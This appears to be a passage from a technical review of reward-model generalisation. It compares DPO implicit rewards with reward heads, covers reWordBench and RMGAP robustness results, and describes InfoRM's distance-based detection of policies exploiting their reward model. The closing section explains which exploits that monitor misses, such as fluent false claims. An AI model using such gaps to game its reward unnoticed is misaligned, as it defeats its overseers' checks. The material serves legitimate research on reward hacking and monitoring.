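| Particular raters' views | New prompts on which people agree | A change of raters on questions that divide people |
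| Surface features | New subjects where better answers still have the favoured style | Any change that separates style from quality |
| Leanings of the base model | New prompts close to the preference pairs | Prompts that the pairs don't cover |

"Accurate" here means in agreement with the careful judgement of the people who now rely on the score.

### Reward heads and token probabilities under new wording

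Rewording a response is a good test of whether its score reflects quality or surface features, because it changes the words but not the meaning. How much the score changes depends partly on how the model computes it. A reward model with a head and a policy trained by DPO can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. The head uses only the last activation, while the DPO score, β × log(π / π₀), depends on the probability of every token in the response. Earlier studies had found that DPO scores rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than scores from a head, and *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why.

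Razin and colleagues prove that a DPO policy can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, contrary to one existing explanation. A DPO score can place every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the probability of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ and β are both 1, a policy that was right one time in a billion would still be right fewer than three times in a billion. They confirmed this on the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The DPO score picked the valid route in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for the reward head, but the DPO policy never wrote a valid route.

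#### What one training step does

Their own explanation comes from following a single training step, with the network frozen so that only the final layer changes. Let z be a response that is not in the training pair. With a reward head, its score changes by

step size × g × h(z) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where h is the last activation for each response and g is the probability that the model had given to the wrong choice. The formula contains activations but no words. If z says the same thing as the chosen response in different words, and the network gives them similar activations, z's score should rise too.

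For a DPO score, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in z with a token in the chosen response, minus the same sum for the rejected response. Apart from a constant factor, each pairing contributes the dot product of the activations just before the two tokens, multiplied by

c = s − p − q + m

Here s is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of z's token at the chosen token's position, and q is the probability of the chosen token at the position of z's token. The last term, m, is the sum over the vocabulary of each entry's probability at one position times its probability at the other.

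Suppose the chosen response says "great" where z says "excellent", and at both positions the policy gives each of these words a probability of 0.4 and a third word 0.2. Then m is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. If z also said "great", c would be 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.56. With "excellent" it is −0.44, so training on "great" lowers the score of "excellent". This happens because the probabilities at each position must sum to one, so raising the probability of "great" lowers the others, and the probability of a likely synonym falls the most.

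Razin and colleagues prove a stronger result for single-token responses. The DPO score's accuracy stays at chance on tokens that never appeared in the training pairs, however long training lasts. Each token has its own row in the output matrix, and training changes only the rows of tokens that appeared as responses. A reward head applies the same weights to every response, so it can rank new tokens correctly if their activations separate good from bad in the same way as those of the training responses.

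#### The experiments

In the experiments on chat and mathematics, the researchers trained the whole network. In the simplest experiment, four small language models learned to prefer hand-written responses that agreed with a statement to ones that disagreed. The reward heads and the DPO scores both ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers reworded the responses, the reward heads still ranked 100 per cent of pairs correctly, but the DPO scores ranked only about 2 per cent correctly. Guessing would get 50 per cent right, so training had reversed the DPO rankings, as would be expected if c were negative.

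The larger experiment used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some runs trained on chat pairs from UltraFeedback and others on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions. GPT-4.1 reworded the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Reward head (%) | DPO score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
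| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The heads were more accurate than the DPO scores on new wording after both kinds of training. In the chat runs, however, rewording and translation lowered the heads' accuracy by 8.7 points and the DPO scores' accuracy by only 4.4, so the heads did better there because they started higher. Razin and colleagues attribute that higher starting accuracy to the same mechanism, since held-out responses also express familiar content in new words.

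The heads had no advantage on new subjects, and after training on chat they were 10 points worse at mathematics and code. The theory gives no reason to expect heads to do better on new subjects, but it doesn't explain why they did worse, which Razin and colleagues leave as an open question. A reward head therefore seems the safer choice for new phrasing but not for new subjects.

Reward heads also did better on Zhou and Li's benchmark, RMGAP, where the Tulu-3 reward model ranked 62.7 per cent of pairs correctly and the Tulu-3 DPO policy ranked 55.4 per cent correctly.

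### What follows when the score depends only on the activation

If two responses have nearly the same last activation, a reward head must give them nearly the same score. The scores can differ by at most the length of the head's weight vector times the distance between the two activations. This helps when the responses are paraphrases, but if one is a sound proof and the other contains a flaw that barely changes the activation, retraining the head alone can't separate them.

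The effects of surface features carry over to new text in the same way. If bullet points move the activation in a direction that the head has learned to score highly, they will raise the score in any subject or language where they move it the same way. So a score that changes little when a response is reworded may still depend on formatting.

Training also leaves w unchanged in some directions. With the network frozen, each step adds to w a multiple of h(chosen) − h(rejected). Suppose both responses in every training pair are in the same language, and changing the language shifts the activation in a direction that no other difference between responses affects. The weight in that direction keeps its initial value. Two French answers would still be comparable, because the shift cancels, but comparing a French answer with an English one would add an arbitrary bonus for one of the languages.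 This is less certain when the whole network is trained, but researchers could easily test it by translating only one response in each pair.

### Rewritten inputs

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, rewrote pairs from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some rewritings imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and errors in transcribed speech. Others add irrelevant text, such as a random web address or "and true is true" repeated five times. A third group targets code, mathematics or safety.

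All ten reward models tested were brittle, regardless of size. This includes the seven with a reward head and the three language models that named the better response. Among the seven, the most accurate model on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 rewritings. A ranking on the original benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which reward model will do best on slightly different text.

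The mathematics pairs in RewardBench show how a surface feature can inflate a benchmark score. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to as low as 73 per cent. A model that judged only by format would have fallen to near zero, so most rankings did not depend on format alone, but in the largest drop more than a fifth of rankings changed with the format. Razin and colleagues' figure of 98.8 per cent comes from the same pairs in their usual format, so format may have contributed to it.

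Some rewritings are unfair tests. One adds the comment "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the faulty one, and a reader could reasonably take these comments as the programmer's judgment of the code. The drops caused by typos and paraphrases are better evidence of how reward models behave in ordinary use.

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording. They trained on HelpSteer2, where raters score each response, and minimized

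(score − rating)² + α × (score − score of a paraphrase)²

with α set to 10. The table compares this model with one trained without the second term.

| RewardBench section | Standard, original text (%) | Standard, rewritten (%) | With paraphrase term, original text (%) | With paraphrase term, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
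| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The extra term improved accuracy on rewritten text in every category except safety, but somewhat reduced accuracy on the original text. Little of the improvement came from handling paraphrases better. On harder chat questions, the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing only went from 6.6 points to 6.4, while the average drop from the other rewritings went from 17.1 points to 8.9. The term seems to make the score less sensitive to the exact text in general. In best-of-64 selection and in training on the selected responses, a language model judge chose the new reward model's results in up to 59 per cent of comparisons.

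### New requests and new ways of phrasing them

Wu and colleagues' rewritings keep the request the same. In RMGAP, the requests call for different levels of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and each request comes in three phrasings. Zhou and Li measure consistency by how often a model ranks the four responses to a task in the same order under all three phrasings.

| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Best of four chosen (%) | Same order under all phrasings (%) |
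|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking a list | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking a list | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as a verifier | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each response | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |

Consistency means little without accuracy, because a scorer that ignored the prompt would always be consistent. The Skywork model does fairly well on both, yet it ranked the responses differently in 42 per cent of cases when only the prompt's phrasing changed. Some of these changes may be trivial, since swapping two nearly tied responses counts as much as reversing the whole order. The much larger Qwen3 model matched Skywork's accuracy when ranking a list but was far less consistent, so size alone doesn't make a model consistent.

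### Stronger writers and longer tasks

Responses from a stronger language model are nearly all fluent and well formatted, so surface features separate them less, and the remaining mistakes are harder to find. Accuracy can also fall for a simpler reason. Suppose that quality and the score's error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of q and e. The probability of ranking a random pair correctly is

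1/2 + arctan(q/e) / π

This is 75 per cent when q and e are equal. If the stronger model's responses vary half as much in quality, it falls to 65 per cent, even though the reward model's errors are no larger. If the responses vary a quarter as much, it falls to 58 per cent.

A drop in accuracy on a stronger model's responses doesn't by itself show that the score has stopped tracking quality. A fair test would use pairs of responses from each model, matched so that experts see equally large quality differences. If the score tracks quality, accuracy should fall on the stronger model's pairs only where the reward model can't check the content. If it tracks style, accuracy should fall in every subject where the stronger model's good and bad answers are similar in style, even if the reward model can check the content.

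RMGAP offers weak evidence about longer responses, because its subjects differ in more than length. Writing has the longest responses, averaging 1,454 tokens, but the Skywork model ranked 67.7 per cent of writing pairs correctly, compared with 65.9 per cent in reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B did worse on writing when it rated each response separately, with 33.0 per cent correct compared with 41.8 per cent in reasoning. These are all single responses, whereas in a task with many steps, an early forecast depends more on which policy completes the work. Changing the policy should therefore reduce accuracy more there than in a short answer.

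### New raters

A reward model's scores can become less accurate when the raters change, even if the prompts, responses and scores stay the same. Suppose that a fifth of all pairs compare a brief answer with a detailed one, and 70 per cent of the original raters prefer the brief one. On the other pairs, 95 per cent of them prefer the same answer. A reward model that always scores the majority's choice higher matches a random original rater 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent of the time.

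If only 40 per cent of the new users prefer brief answers, overall accuracy falls to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 per cent. This decline is modest even though the model now gives the higher score to the minority's choice on every disputed pair. A developer has to report accuracy on the disputed pairs separately to detect the problem.

RMGAP doesn't test this kind of change, because its prompts state the preference, while real users often leave such preferences unsaid.

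### Noticing a failure in use

When the prompts or responses have changed, a developer can look for warning signs inside the reward model before collecting new labels. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model to compress each prompt and response into a short list of numbers, s, and to compute the score from s alone. The loss rewards agreement with the preference labels and penalizes the amount of information s retains about the text.

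They then had GPT-4 identify responses in which a trained policy had exploited flaws in its reward model. For most of these, s was far from its values for responses the policy wrote before reinforcement learning.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found the same pattern with four language models on 15 datasets. They replaced an earlier measure based on clusters with the Mahalanobis distance:

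1. Compute s for many responses from the starting policy. Record the average, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
2. For a new response, compute D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).
3. Compare D² with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as s has numbers. Flag the response if a value this large would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.
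4. Track the share of responses flagged.

The covariance matrix gives more weight to shifts in directions where the starting responses vary little. If two uncorrelated numbers have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 in the first gives a distance of 0.5, while the same shift in the second gives a distance of 5. If s has 128 numbers and follows a normal distribution, a typical starting response has a distance of about 11, and the threshold is about 13.

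When policies trained against ordinary reward models, the share of flagged responses stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training at that point gave better policies than continuing. The policy can train against another reward model, but the check itself requires one of this compressed kind. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's activations did not reliably correspond to responses that exploited it.

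Compression may also make the score more accurate on unfamiliar data. With Llama 2 7B as the base model, it raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 64.9 to 68.7 per cent, while accuracy on held-out pairs from the training datasets hardly changed. With Qwen2.5 7B, the gain on RewardBench was only 1.2 points.

#### What the distance would miss

GPT-4 checked for only three faults: heavy repetition, needless caution and straying from the question. These tend to produce odd text, and the evidence doesn't cover fluent, relevant answers that make false claims, such as those about product features in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. The distance will also miss faults that were already common in the starting policy, because that policy's responses helped to set μ and Σ. It can't detect a property that s leaves out, and training tends to remove from s whatever didn't help predict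 the original labels.

A change of raters leaves every distance exactly as it was, so only new labels can reveal it.

The check can also raise false alarms. Miao and colleagues tested it during reinforcement learning, where a large distance usually meant a fault. On a new subject, responses may lie far from the old ones because they are about something else. A developer can reduce this problem by computing μ and Σ from the starting policy's answers to the new prompts. Responses from a stronger model may also be unusual because they are better. The distance doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad, so someone still has to read the flagged responses.
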